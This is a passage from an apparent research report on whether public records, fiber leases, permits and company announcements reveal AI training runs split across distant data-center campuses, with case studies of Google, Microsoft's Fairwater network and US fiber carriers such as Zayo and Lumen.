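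Patel and colleagues report that New Albany, one of the Ohio sites, had TPUv4 chips, which Google used for Gemini Ultra, and two later generations of TPU. They don't claim that Google trained any particular Gemini model at any particular campus, and Google may well have had TPUv4 chips in many other places. They also describe Google software that can divide a synchronous run among several campuses within a region. If Google couldn't divide a run across regions in 2023, Ultra's sites were probably in one region, perhaps one of these two. That is a reasonable guess, but the public evidence doesn't go much further.

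### The network between the sites

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes Google's networks for AI chips in more detail, dividing them into three layers. Chips within a pod have their own fast links. Virgo, a new network, connects the pods to each other, and can join 134,000 of Google's TPU 8t chips with 47 petabits per second of capacity between the two halves of the network. Jupiter, an older network that DCD described in 2023 as central to Google's training system, connects the chips to storage and ordinary computers. According to Siman-Tov and Singh, Google also uses Jupiter to connect several sites "for very large training runs".

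A month later, Koley and Singh (2026) added in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that Virgo can extend across several data centers, and that Google's software can make up to a million TPU 8t chips work as one logical cluster. The two posts are consistent if Virgo mainly connects buildings within a campus, as Google's slogan "campus as a computer" suggests, while Jupiter and the long-distance network connect the campuses. A million chips would need about eight Virgo networks of 134,000 chips each. Google doesn't specify whether these networks would all be on one campus.

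Some of Google's statements describe what it has done, and others describe what its equipment can do. The technical reports on Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 describe training runs that took place. The 2026 posts advertise a cloud service, and most of their figures are maximums. The remark about Jupiter falls in between because it describes a current practice without specifying a model, site or date.

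Google also does not publish the capacity of the links between its own campuses. Virgo's 47 petabits per second is close to the upper end of what Meta plans between the regions of its Prometheus cluster, but Google's figure applies within one network, over much shorter distances. Koley and Singh mention petabit capacity over longer distances, but they are describing a product that connects customers' own computers to Google's cloud.

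### Why training adds so little to see

According to Koley and Singh, Google's global network has more than 10 million kilometers of fiber on land and under the sea and connects 43 cloud regions. That length almost certainly counts each strand separately, because that much cable would go around the Earth 250 times. With 144 strands per cable, it would be about 69,000 kilometers of cable. Traffic on the network grew tenfold between 2020 and 2025, or nearly 60 percent a year.

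Google would probably add long-distance capacity every year even if it trained each model at one site, so a new Google cable is only weak evidence that it trains across sites. By contrast, a new cable between two AI campuses is good evidence that they work together if the company has never run its own network, because it would have few other uses for the cable.

Outsiders can't infer much from the absence of a new cable either. A two-trillion-parameter model needs 6.4 terabits per second if each exchange is spread over five seconds, which would take 16 transceivers of 400 Gbps at each end of the link. Patel and colleagues describe transceivers that plug directly into ordinary data-center switches and reach 120 kilometers or more, with up to 64 of them sharing a fiber pair. All the links in the Iowa and Nebraska group are within that range unless a cable takes a long detour, so they wouldn't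 need amplifier huts along the way. Where Google already has a spare fiber pair, or room on one in use, it could add the capacity for a run of this size with a routine equipment upgrade inside two buildings.

The new campuses in Lincoln and Papillion left traces when Google connected them to the rest of its network, which presumably involved permits, contractors and digging. But every data center needs such a connection, including one that only stores email.

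The traffic has other explanations too. Patel and colleagues mention Spanner, the database behind YouTube and Gmail, which can run across data centers worldwide. Cloud customers share the same infrastructure. AI work also produces large transfers that aren't part of training across sites, such as moving a dataset to the chips that will use it. Koley and Singh calculate that transferring a petabyte takes 22.2 hours at 100 Gbps and about 40 minutes at 3.2 Tbps. Anyone who saw only the total volume could easily mistake a few such transfers for an exchange of gradients.

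Synchronous training would produce regular bursts of traffic. Google's engineers can see these because they monitor parts of their network at intervals of less than a millisecond. Koley and Singh write that conventional monitoring, which takes a reading every 30 seconds, usually misses such bursts. Outside carriers cannot take either kind of measurement on Google's own links.

This applies to runs that fit within the spare capacity of an existing network. Epoch AI's design needs 120 fiber pairs. Google is unlikely to have that many spare over the whole 1,100 kilometers between Iowa and Ohio, but it might already have them within either region. New fiber construction between the two regions would therefore be much stronger evidence of a shared training run than new construction within one of them.

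### What the official could establish

An official with a map of Google's campuses could immediately tell whether two of them are linked, but would learn almost nothing about whether they shared a training run. Google's network connects 43 cloud regions, and data can travel between any of the 903 possible pairs. For Gemini Ultra, the official also wouldn't know which pairs to examine.

For Gemini, the reported shared run is the evidence that the links had enough capacity, whereas normally capacity would be established first. If Google trained Ultra synchronously at several sites and spent 97 percent of the time on useful steps, the links must have been large enough for that model. This inference depends entirely on Google's account. The only outside information about capacity is an unsourced sentence from SemiAnalysis about fiber upgrades, which gives no numbers.

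The official can be fairly sure that Google uses the link. But Google's customers and its other services share the network, so this rules out few of the link's possible uses.

Google's technical reports describe pods that train synchronously on different shares of the text, which by definition makes them part of one run. According to Kurian, Gemini Ultra's pods were at separate sites. If Google's report is accurate, Gemini 2.5 was trained across several buildings, and probably across several sites.

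No outsider has verified Google's account, but there are good reasons to believe it. Google made the same basic claim in two reports a year and a half apart, and its engineers described the software and the failures in some detail. NVIDIA has since shown that a much smaller run can work over a longer distance than any within Google's two regions. Many of the people who worked on the models would also have known if the claim was false, and a false claim would have gained Google little.

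Without Google's statements, the official would know only that the company has large campuses near each other, probably full of TPUs, with plenty of fiber in the area. That would show that Google could train one model across them, but all of this would be equally true if Google had trained a separate model at each campus.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon are already close to that situation. The remark about Jupiter makes it likely that at least some of Google's recent large runs involved more than one site, but the official would have to ask Google whether these two did.

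## Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft has named two campuses, in Wisconsin and Georgia, and described a fiber network meant to let them train models together. When it announced the network, it did not name any model trained at both. Google, by contrast, has disclosed that it trained models across several sites, but not where those sites are.

The campuses are roughly 700 miles (1,130 kilometers) apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft calls them Fairwater sites, after a design it is repeating at other locations. Each site holds its GPUs in a two-story building, because stacking the racks shortens the cables between them. The AI wide-area network (AI WAN) connects the sites.

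### From September 2025 to June 2026

Microsoft introduced the Wisconsin site, in the village of Mount Pleasant, in September 2025. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes three buildings with 1.2 million square feet of floor space on 315 acres, and mentions identical sites under construction elsewhere in the United States. The post already named the AI WAN and said it was for training across distant regions. Microsoft had not yet connected the site to the others, since it wrote of what would follow "as we connect this facility with other regional datacenters".

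The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, and Microsoft announced it in November. This time Microsoft wrote in the present tense that the Fairwater sites "are directly connected to each other". But the Wisconsin site wasn't running yet. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* (2025) gives early 2026 as the planned start, and the equipment came online that April. Microsoft could therefore have been describing finished fiber or a plan, but the two sites could not yet have been training a model together. Elsewhere in the announcement, Microsoft wrote that the network "will connect" multiple sites. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, wrote in the same month that the combined system would integrate hundreds of thousands of its GPUs for large-scale training.

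In April 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the Wisconsin site was going live ahead of schedule. In early June NVIDIA described it as live and "connected with a similar AI factory in Georgia". On June 23, Microsoft (2026) announced that the facility was fully operational. That press release covers jobs, local suppliers and a second facility next door, due in 2028, but it doesn't mention Georgia or the AI WAN.

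NVIDIA's sentence is therefore the clearest statement about the link made while both sites were running. NVIDIA isn't a neutral source, because it sells Microsoft the chips and much of the network equipment, and it published the sentence to promote their partnership. But it also worked with Microsoft on the network inside these sites, so it was in a good position to know.

### What the network carries

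Microsoft connects its GPUs at three levels. Very fast links connect the 72 GPUs in a rack, an Ethernet network with 800 Gbps per GPU connects the racks within a site, and the AI WAN connects the sites. Microsoft wrote that all traffic previously had to use the network between racks, but that customers can now send each kind of traffic over the level that suits it.

The AI WAN also keeps AI traffic apart from the websites, email and business software on the rest of Microsoft's cloud. This separation would make the traffic easier to interpret. A large flow between two Google campuses could be YouTube videos, but a large flow on the AI WAN would have to be AI work of some kind.

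The Fairwater sites might exchange gradients, or one might send the other a dataset or a copy of a finished model. The volume of traffic would often show which they were doing. A copy of a model with 2 trillion parameters is as large as one of its gradients, about 4 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Copying a new version to the other site every hour would move 96 terabytes a day, while exchanging gradients every five seconds would move about 69,000 terabytes a day in each direction. Microsoft can presumably measure the volume on its own equipment, but an outsider can't.

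The network also connects to Microsoft's earlier AI supercomputers, and the company wants to move work among all these machines so that few chips sit idle. Microsoft says private connections also link its distributed GPU clusters to the ordinary services in its cloud regions. Synchronous training is harder across different generations of chips, because engineers would have to give the older site a smaller share of the training data.

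Microsoft nevertheless seems to have synchronous training in mind. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, Azure, described all the GPUs sharing their results and then updating the model at the same time. In the same announcement, Microsoft promises "nearly real-time model training" across sites, but this looser phrase could also cover schedules in which the sites combine their results less often.

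Russinovich said that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet, because nobody had reached Microsoft's scale. Google had trained Gemini Ultra at multiple sites about two years earlier, though possibly all within one region. His remark suggests that Microsoft had little experience with training across regions when it announced the network.

Data Center Frontier describes a different division of labor, in which pre-training typically stays at one site, another campus handles reinforcement learning (in which a model improves by trial and reward), and evaluation and synthetic data generation run wherever there is spare capacity. That would be easier to run, since these jobs don't need a full exchange of gradients between sites every few seconds. But the article is weak evidence of what Microsoft does, because it doesn't attribute this division to anyone at Microsoft,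 and a note at the end discloses that its staff wrote parts of it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. The arrangement is still plausible, because Microsoft lists the same stages and notes that each has its own requirements.

The distance would not prevent synchronous training. Light needs about 5.6 milliseconds to cover 700 miles of fiber, only slightly more than in NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn. Microsoft says it made the connections as direct as possible, but it hasn't published a measured delay.

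### The 120,000 miles

Microsoft described its 120,000 miles of fiber in two ways. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft wrote that it had deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the AI WAN, including both new cables and repurposed ones it had acquired years earlier. In *Infinite scale*, it wrote that it had delivered "over 120,000 new fiber miles across the US last year". The two descriptions conflict on whether all the fiber was new, and if the second is correct, perhaps only some of it was for AI.

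Both descriptions could be true if "new" meant new to Microsoft's network, regardless of when the fiber was made. The difference matters to outsiders because reused fiber may leave no new permits to find. Microsoft later updated *Infinite scale* to explain more clearly how it optimizes its network, according to an editor's note. The note doesn't mention the mileage.

On either description, 120,000 miles cannot be the length of the cable. It would go around the Earth nearly five times. Laid between Wisconsin and Atlanta, it would make 171 separate 700-mile cables, and at one amplifier hut every 80 to 100 kilometers, those cables would need about 2,000 huts. The figure makes sense as a count of fiber miles. A single 700-mile cable with 171 strands would then account for all of it:

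120,000 fiber miles / 700 route miles ≈ 171 strands

A single cable of ordinary size could account for all 120,000 fiber miles. With 144 strands, the cable would be 833 miles long, slightly more than the distance between the two sites.

The other totals that Microsoft has published are hard to reconcile:

| Source | Fiber in the whole network | Capacity of the whole network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Converge Digest, on a 2025 presentation | 275,000 miles | Over 2 Pbps |
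| Microsoft, after its November 2025 conference | Over 500,000 miles | "More than 4" Pbps, and also 18 Pbps |

Microsoft wrote that the 120,000 miles had increased its total mileage by more than 25 percent in one year. If the new total was about 500,000 miles, the increase was about 32 percent from 380,000, which fits. Starting from Converge Digest's figure of 275,000 miles, the increase would be 44 percent and the new total only 395,000. The capacity figures are further apart. Microsoft gives both 4 and 18 Pbps in consecutive sentences of one post, and says that capacity has tripled since the end of its 2024 fiscal year. Tripling to 18 Pbps implies about 6 Pbps in the middle of 2024, well above the 2 Pbps that Converge Digest reported a year later. The totals presumably count different things, such as all fiber or only long-distance fiber, but Microsoft doesn't explain them.

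Data Center Frontier reported that 120,000 new miles of fiber expanded Microsoft's "AI networking footprint" by more than 25 percent, but Microsoft appears to have meant its whole network. The article's wording implies that Microsoft already had a very large AI network before Fairwater.

Microsoft's announcements don't say how many strands run between Wisconsin and Atlanta or how much data they can carry. The figure of 171 strands is an upper limit that assumes Microsoft put every mile of the fiber on this one route. At Meta's 51.2 Tbps per pair, the resulting 85 pairs would carry about 4.4 Pbps in each direction, less than the 6 Pbps links in Epoch AI's design. A cable that followed roads for 1,000 miles would lower the limit to 120 strands. The real number is probably much smaller, because the AI WAN also serves other sites. Dividing the fiber evenly among five routes of equal length, for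 example, would reduce the 171 strands to 34 per route, or 17 pairs.

Guthrie's figure of 400 terabits could describe one link or the whole network. Carrying it would take only eight fiber pairs at the same rate. Over 700 miles, eight pairs would use 11,200 miles of fiber, less than a tenth of the total.

Today's models would need only a small share of the fiber. A 2-trillion-parameter model that spread its gradient exchange over five seconds would use only part of one pair. Microsoft wrote that the network is designed to support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At 100 trillion, spreading the exchange over five seconds would take about 320 Tbps, which is close to Guthrie's figure. Finishing it in a quarter of a second would take 6.4 Pbps, more than the ceiling for the whole route. If Microsoft meant the claim literally, it must plan on sending gradients while the chips compute,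 or on exchanging them less often.

### Runs at Fairwater

OpenAI is the most likely customer to have trained a model at both sites. It lists Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers among the machines it uses to train its most advanced models, along with a site in Abilene, Texas, that it runs with Oracle's cloud business. The list appears in OpenAI's description of Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that spreads each transfer over many paths and steers around failed ones.

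*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by MRC's developers, gives some details of pre-training jobs that used MRC on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs. The 50,000-GPU job ran on what the paper calls Cluster A, which used the same type of NVIDIA chip as Fairwater. Jobs of this size don't need two campuses, because the paper's network design can connect 131,072 GPUs in one cluster and Microsoft claims hundreds of thousands of GPUs for each Fairwater site.

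The paper mentions in passing that an extension of the protocol's addressing scheme forwards data between clusters, which could be in neighboring buildings or in different states. Most of the measurements are of much shorter paths than the one between the Fairwater sites. In one test, a tiny message took about 6.5 microseconds to cross a cluster, while light would take about 860 times as long to get from Wisconsin to Atlanta. It is also unlikely that a run across both sites had finished by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, only a month after Microsoft began starting up the equipment in Wisconsin.

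Microsoft and NVIDIA didn't name a model trained across both sites when they announced the network, or when the Wisconsin site went live. Their statements are good evidence that Microsoft intended joint training, because it spent money on dedicated fiber for it and explained why a single site would not be enough. Microsoft could still keep most runs at one site if its models fit there or the combined system proves unreliable. It would then use the same fiber to move data and finished models, and the route would look the same.

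The growth of the Wisconsin campus makes this more likely. Microsoft says it chose distant sites because of land and power. State filings put the campus at close to 900 megawatts when complete, according to Data Center Frontier. Epoch AI's design fits 3.7 million GPUs into ten gigawatts. At that ratio, 900 megawatts would power about 330,000. As Microsoft adds chips in Mount Pleasant, it can train larger models there without using the Georgia site.

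### What local records show

Readers of local news in Wisconsin could have learned a lot about the campus without Microsoft's announcements. The company took over land where the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had planned to build factories. Construction began in 2023, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026), which relays reporting by DCD. In late 2023 Microsoft got permission to expand by about 1,000 acres, and it kept buying land, including 158 acres for $43 million in August 2025.

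The village board has since approved up to 15 more data centers (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026). *Mount Pleasant*, a page of notes compiled from public reports, lists 1,900 acres of Microsoft purchases in the area and 15 planned buildings of 568,000 to 580,000 square feet each. Together, the buildings would have about seven times the floor area of the first Fairwater facility.

The most useful records are about electricity. The state filings list the first phase's peak demand as about 400 megawatts, and local reporting confirmed that Microsoft had prepaid for grid upgrades. By Epoch AI's ratio, 400 megawatts would power about 150,000 GPUs. From the filings alone, an outsider could have concluded that this was one of the largest data centers in the country, and probably one for AI, but could not have proved that it held GPUs.

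Microsoft's *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) describes the company's attempts to find and reduce a hum in June and July, just after the facility opened. The hum is evidence that equipment was running, but not of what the equipment was computing.

Overhead images might also have suggested that the two campuses are related, because Fairwater sites share a design. The Wisconsin cooling system has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, which should be easy to see from above. The same layout in Georgia would suggest that the two sites have the same function, but not that a cable joins them.

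All of these traces concern land, buildings, power or noise. The official with two campuses on a map could have learned from them that Microsoft was building a huge site in Wisconsin, but would have had no reason to pair it with one 700 miles away. Permits along the route would be more informative, as would a statement from a carrier that sells fiber to large cloud companies. But Microsoft already owned some of the cables, so permits for new construction might cover only part of the route, and a carrier that leases out dark fiber would not know what Microsoft sends over it.

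### The five questions

The fiber link between the Fairwater campuses almost certainly exists. Microsoft and NVIDIA have both described it publicly, and OpenAI's engineers, who use the Fairwater machines, would know if the claim were false. Without the announcements, the official could have assumed only that each campus had some connection to the rest of Microsoft's cloud, as all of Microsoft's data centers do.

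Microsoft has not published the network's capacity, but it is probably large enough to train a model with a few trillion parameters. One fully equipped fiber pair would be enough for that, and Microsoft is unlikely to have built a separate network only to install less. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the capacity is enough for the much larger models that Microsoft mentions.

The users are easier to identify than on Google's network. Microsoft controls the fiber and reserves it for AI, and it lists OpenAI, its own Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistant among the users that the connected sites support. NVIDIA also lists Microsoft Foundry, a service for business customers. These groups develop different models, so two of them could be doing separate training runs at the same time, one in each state, and both runs could use the fiber.

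The network probably carries training traffic at least some of the time, since that is its main stated purpose. Microsoft has a commercial reason to describe its sites as one machine, because it sells computing power to AI developers who want the largest cluster they can get. This is more a reason to doubt how well the sites work as one machine than to doubt that Microsoft uses them for training at all.

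It is still unclear whether the two sites have ever worked on one run. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, came closest to claiming it when he described "a network of sites supporting that one job". But he was explaining the design, and a site that only produces synthetic text could also count as supporting the job. Google went further in its report on Gemini Ultra, naming the model and explaining how it had divided the work among its chips. A similar report on a model trained at Fairwater would answer the question if it also named the sites.

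## Fiber leases and new routes in the United States

Microsoft itself announced its fiber network. When a company leases fiber or buys wavelengths, the carrier and the equipment makers also have a reason to publicize the deal, because they want more customers. Their announcements for one link in Georgia cover nearly everything about the fiber, while some carriers report only the total value of their contracts.

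### Twelve strands in Georgia

WhiteFiber, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, launched a product in October 2026 that makes two data centers 83 kilometers apart work as one cluster. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the buildings belong to the data-center operator QTS and that the link uses 12 strands of dark fiber from the carrier Zayo. WhiteFiber claims a capacity of 136 Tbps and guarantees a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Both sites are in Georgia, according to *Scale-across AI*, a case study by DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment.

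The 83-kilometer distance and the 0.9-millisecond round trip are consistent. Light takes 0.83 milliseconds to travel 83 kilometers of fiber and back, which leaves 0.07 milliseconds for the equipment. In 0.9 milliseconds, light could cover at most 90 kilometers each way, so the 83 kilometers is probably the length of the cable rather than the distance on a map. Haim, a DriveNets marketing director, writes in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that the 136 Tbps is the total in one direction. That is about 23 Tbps for each of the six fiber pairs, less than half of what Meta puts on one. Someone who knew only the number of strands could have estimated a ceiling of about 307 Tbps, more than twice the stated capacity.

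The link is fast enough for synchronous training of a big model. It could send the gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters in 0.24 seconds, about 5 percent of a five-second training step. Its capacity has grown 22 percent since July, when WhiteFiber (2026) reported 111.2 Tbps over the same distance and wrote that it was using only part of the fiber's spectrum. The engineers presumably got the increase by using more of the spectrum, which nobody outside the two buildings could have seen.

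Haim reports that DriveNets' training jobs ran about as fast across the two sites as at one site, even with the methods that exchange the most data. But the test was small. DriveNets (2026) compared two GPU racks at one site with one rack at each site, and a rack of these GPUs (NVIDIA's H200) holds only dozens of them. If each site had 64 GPUs with 400 Gbps ports, each site could send at most 25.6 Tbps, less than a fifth of the link's capacity. The GPUs therefore had about as much bandwidth between the sites as they would have had inside one building. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have to send far more traffic through the same fiber, and it's unclear how much this would slow training.

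The companies also described the link differently on the same morning in July. DriveNets called it a live commercial network, "proven at production scale rather than in a lab." WhiteFiber's release, published half an hour earlier, described the system as used so far for research and demonstration, with a commercial launch planned for later in the year. WhiteFiber's description is more believable, because a company has little reason to play down its own product. Haim's statement that everyone believed GPUs had to sit under one roof is also exaggerated, since Google had already reported in 2023 that it trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers.

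In this case, the fiber's owner, length, capacity and lessee are all public, but its purpose is public only in general terms. WhiteFiber rents its cluster to other companies. It also advertises the link to customers who need to keep working when one site fails or whose data has to stay in a particular jurisdiction. Any customer could use the two sites to train one model, or to run many small jobs that never use the link. WhiteFiber's launch announcement, as Lagonsin reports it, doesn't name a customer or a model.

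### NVIDIA's share of 8,000 miles

The same carrier, Zayo, has a much larger deal that reveals less. In April 2026 Zayo announced 8,000 route miles of construction, made possible by an anchor customer, a large buyer that commits before the work is done. Zayo described the customer as "a leading global AI infrastructure partner" and listed the cities the routes would connect. In August Zayo announced that it was building more than 8,000 miles of new long-haul fiber with NVIDIA. The two announcements almost certainly concern the same deal, because the mileage and the number of new routes match, and Zayo promised in April to give more details later.

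The August announcement makes the construction sound newer than it is. According to the April version, the six new routes total 3,000 miles, and the other 5,000 miles are overbuilds, which add fiber along routes where Zayo already has some. An overbuild may need little digging if the existing route has empty conduit. Someone looking for traces on the ground should therefore start with these new routes:

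- Las Vegas to Reno
- Denver to Chicago
- Dallas to Austin
- Columbus to Indianapolis
- Atlanta to Ashburn, Virginia
- Kansas City to Omaha

The cables must be very thick. Zayo gives the 8,000 route miles as more than 15 million fiber miles, so the average is

15,000,000 fiber miles / 8,000 route miles ≈ 1,900 strands

or about 940 fiber pairs. At Meta's 51.2 Tbps per pair, an average cable could carry 48 Pbps, which is the most that Meta plans between two regions of its Prometheus cluster and eight times what Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design needs on each link. A tenth of the strands would be enough for 4.8 Pbps. The capacity of the cables therefore doesn't help an outsider decide what they are for, because almost any part of them would be enough for almost any training run.

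A Zayo spokesperson said in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* (Casper, 2026) that NVIDIA is a customer and not an investor, that it will have "significant access" to capacity on all the routes, and that Zayo will sell the rest to others. NVIDIA's share is the important number, but neither announcement gives the number of strands it gets on any route or the buildings where they end.

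Even a full strand count might not show which company is training which model. NVIDIA mostly sells chips to companies that train models, and Zayo's August announcement has a lot about neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. NVIDIA may want the fiber so that its customers can connect the GPUs they buy, in which case the company on the contract would not be the one training the model. This is a guess, but it fits the announcement better than the idea that NVIDIA plans to train one model of its own from Reno to Atlanta.

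The locations of the new routes are also weak evidence of who will use them. One route ends in Omaha, near Google's campuses in Nebraska and Iowa, and another runs from Atlanta, where Microsoft has a Fairwater site, to Ashburn. Nothing in the announcements links either route to Google or Microsoft. Ashburn is one of the main places in the country where networks meet, so a carrier could sell fiber between Atlanta and Ashburn to dozens of companies.

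### Unnamed tenants

In February 2026, Light Source Communications, a smaller builder of dark fiber networks, announced a 500-mile route between St. Louis and Tulsa. The route will have eight amplifier sites and a "hyperscale tenant", according to Tulsa Today's *LSC Accelerates AI Infrastructure With 500-Mile Dark Fiber Route*, and Light Source expects to finish it by the third quarter of 2027. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the tenant is one of a few companies.

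Light Source says that all of its networks have a hyperscale tenant, including a 60-mile route in Las Vegas, a ring of more than 335 miles around Phoenix and a network through about 20 municipalities around Indianapolis. It seems to finance everything it builds by signing a cloud company first and then selling the remaining fiber to others. A hyperscale tenant on the Tulsa route is therefore no sign that the tenant is connecting an AI campus near St. Louis to another near Tulsa. The cable might also be one leg of a longer route.

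The number of amplifier sites also does not show whether a route carries training traffic. Eight sites divide 500 miles (805 kilometers) into nine stretches of about 89 kilometers, which is normal spacing for any long route. The size of the buildings would be more useful, since it grows with the number of lit fiber pairs.

Wavelength deals are even harder to interpret. In June 2026 LOGIX Fiber Networks (2026), a Texas carrier, announced a multi-terabit deployment of wavelengths for a "leading global technology company". A few terabits per second is small next to WhiteFiber's link, but it's in the range that training can require. The 340-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained in Chicago and Ashburn needed about 0.5 Tbps with the exchange spread over the whole step, and a 2-trillion-parameter model would need 6.4 Tbps. Several terabits per second would also suit a company copying stored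 data between two sites every night.

A carrier can often add such a customer without construction. In a 2025 test, AT&T sent 1.6 Tbps on a single wavelength over 296 kilometers of its network between Newark and Philadelphia, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AT&T sets 1.6 Tbps long distance speed record* (2025). The test signal was four times as fast as AT&T's fastest wavelengths in normal use, and it traveled alongside live customer traffic on other wavelengths. Four wavelengths at that speed would be enough for the 2-trillion-parameter model.

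Lumen, a carrier with about 350,000 route miles, sells custom networks under the name Private Connectivity Fabric. Lumen (2026) reported in its April proxy filing that it had closed nearly $13 billion of these deals with hyperscalers, neoclouds, social platforms and AI companies. In its third-quarter results, Lumen (2026) reported that the total had passed $13.5 billion and that sales of wavelengths to business customers had risen 22 percent in one quarter.

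Lumen's totals are more trustworthy than most marketing claims because the company is publicly traded, and false totals would expose it to lawsuits and regulators. But a dollar total can't be converted into miles or strands of fiber. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $60,000 per kilometer, $13.5 billion would pay to bury roughly 225,000 kilometers of cable, or 40 percent of Lumen's existing network. Lumen is unlikely to be burying nearly that much. Most of the money presumably pays for fiber in conduit that Lumen already owns, along with equipment and years of maintenance.

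| Deal | Customer | Ends of the link | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WhiteFiber | Named, but its own customers are not | Two QTS data centers in Georgia | 136 Tbps |
| Zayo and NVIDIA | Named four months after the routes | Pairs of cities | About 1,900 strands on average, with NVIDIA's share unknown |
| Light Source | "Hyperscale tenant" | St. Louis and Tulsa | Not announced |
| Lumen | Types of company | Not part of the totals | Dollar totals only |

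The smallest deal in the table, WhiteFiber's, has the most public information. WhiteFiber is selling the link itself as a product, so it has good reason to publish the distance and speed. A cloud company that trains its own models gains little from publishing such details, and its carrier may have promised not to.

### What each purchase leaves behind

A press release is optional, but a purchase also creates records that the parties can't avoid:

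| Record | Who holds it | What it contains | Can the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark-fiber lease | Carrier and customer | Customer, endpoints, number of strands, length of the lease | Rarely |
| Wavelength order | Carrier and customer | Customer, endpoints, data rate | Rarely |
| Construction permit | Road agencies, cities and other landowners | Builder, exact path, dates | Often, on request |
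| Amplifier site | Planning office, power company | Location, owner, size of the building | Often, and anyone can see the building |
| Equipment order | Manufacturer and buyer | Type and quantity | Only if one of them announces it |
| Securities filing | Regulator | Money, types of customer | Yes |

Permits are the most precise public record of where a cable runs, and researchers have used public records to draw fiber maps. But a permit normally names the builder rather than the tenant. Zayo will build, own and operate all the routes in the NVIDIA deal, so the permits between Kansas City and Omaha should carry Zayo's name or a contractor's. Someone with every permit for the six new routes could map them accurately and still not know that NVIDIA was involved.

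Amplifier sites have the same weakness, since they also belong to the carrier, but they have the advantage of taking time to build. Troy Lupe, Zayo's chief network officer, said in a Zayo announcement that long-haul construction "requires years of planning, permitting, materials, and disciplined execution." An official who watched planning offices would therefore often hear of a new long route well before it carried any data, but would get no such warning of a lease on existing fiber.

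Equipment makers know things the public doesn't. In the same announcement, Zayo said it had reserved a large part of its expected cable needs through 2030 from Corning, the fiber maker. Corning will know how much cable Zayo orders, and perhaps the strand counts, but not necessarily which customer will use it. A company that supplies switches or transceivers for a specific link is likely to know more, because it helps design the link. Some of what outsiders know about the WhiteFiber link comes from DriveNets, including which state it is in and the size of the training test.

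The most useful records are carriers' leases and capacity contracts, which the public rarely sees. Zayo's lease with WhiteFiber presumably specifies 12 strands between two addresses, and its contract with NVIDIA must specify how much capacity NVIDIA gets and where. An official who could read every carrier's contracts could find out in an afternoon whether anyone had leased fiber directly between two campuses. A government could probably obtain such contracts with a subpoena or by requiring carriers to report them, though it would first need a legal basis and a list of the carriers to ask.

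A wavelength order states the data rate, so it shows whether the link is large enough for a particular model. A dark-fiber lease sets only an upper limit on that rate, as WhiteFiber's unused spectrum illustrates. However, a long lease stays in the carrier's files for many years after the deal. Neither contract would show what the customer sends.

When a company buys fiber from several sources, any one carrier's records are also incomplete. *AT&T Said It Added Record 769,000 Internet Connections in Third Quarter* (Keith, 2026) reports that AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, cited Amazon and Microsoft as companies that work with AT&T on high-capacity connections. Microsoft therefore uses an outside carrier as well as the fiber it controls for its AI sites. AT&T could show a government its part of Microsoft's network, but only Microsoft has a record of the whole network.

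### One route among many

Records of specific leases are valuable because the total amount of fiber is so large. Zayo says its network has 32 million fiber miles on 224,000 route miles, an average of 143 strands along each route mile. Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles equal about 0.4 percent of Zayo's fiber miles. On the cables Zayo is now building, which have about 1,900 strands each, the same 120,000 fiber miles would fill only 64 miles of route.

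Links that could support a shared training run are smaller still. WhiteFiber's 12 strands over 52 miles make 624 fiber miles, or about 0.002 percent of Zayo's network. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model could be trained over five fiber pairs if the data exchange lasted the whole training step. Five pairs between two campuses 700 miles apart would make 7,000 fiber miles, or 0.02 percent of the network. Leases of this size would be too small to notice in a carrier's published mileage.

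This argument applies only to totals. An official who already suspects two particular campuses would ignore Zayo's fiber in other states and look only at the cables that run near both. The size of the network is therefore a much bigger obstacle to finding an unknown pair of sites than to checking a known one.

The amount of fiber is also growing fast, which weakens the evidence from any one new route. A white paper from the Fiber Broadband Association found that US data centers bought 330 percent more bandwidth in 2024 than in 2020, or growth of about 44 percent a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber Seen as Critical Infrastructure for AI-Driven Data Center Expansion* (2026), the paper also estimates that the country may need 187,000 route miles by 2029, up from about 95,000. Since Zayo alone claims 224,000 route miles, the association must be counting something narrower, perhaps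 only routes that matter to data centers. The association represents companies that sell fiber, so it has an interest in a high forecast. But Zayo, which in January 2025 intended to build 5,000 new route miles by 2030, has also raised its target to 15,000.

To see why this matters, suppose the official starts with some odds that two campuses share a training run, and then learns that someone is building a new cable between them. The odds change like this:

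odds after = odds before × P(new cable | shared run) / P(new cable | no shared run)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the official starts with a 20 percent chance of a shared run, or odds of 1 to 4. A shared run would lead to a new cable half the time, since existing fiber would often be enough. In a quiet market, two campuses without a shared run would get a new cable only 5 percent of the time, so seeing one multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability to 71 percent. In a construction boom, carriers might connect 30 percent of such pairs anyway, so a new cable multiplies the odds by only 1.7 and raises the probability to 29 percent.

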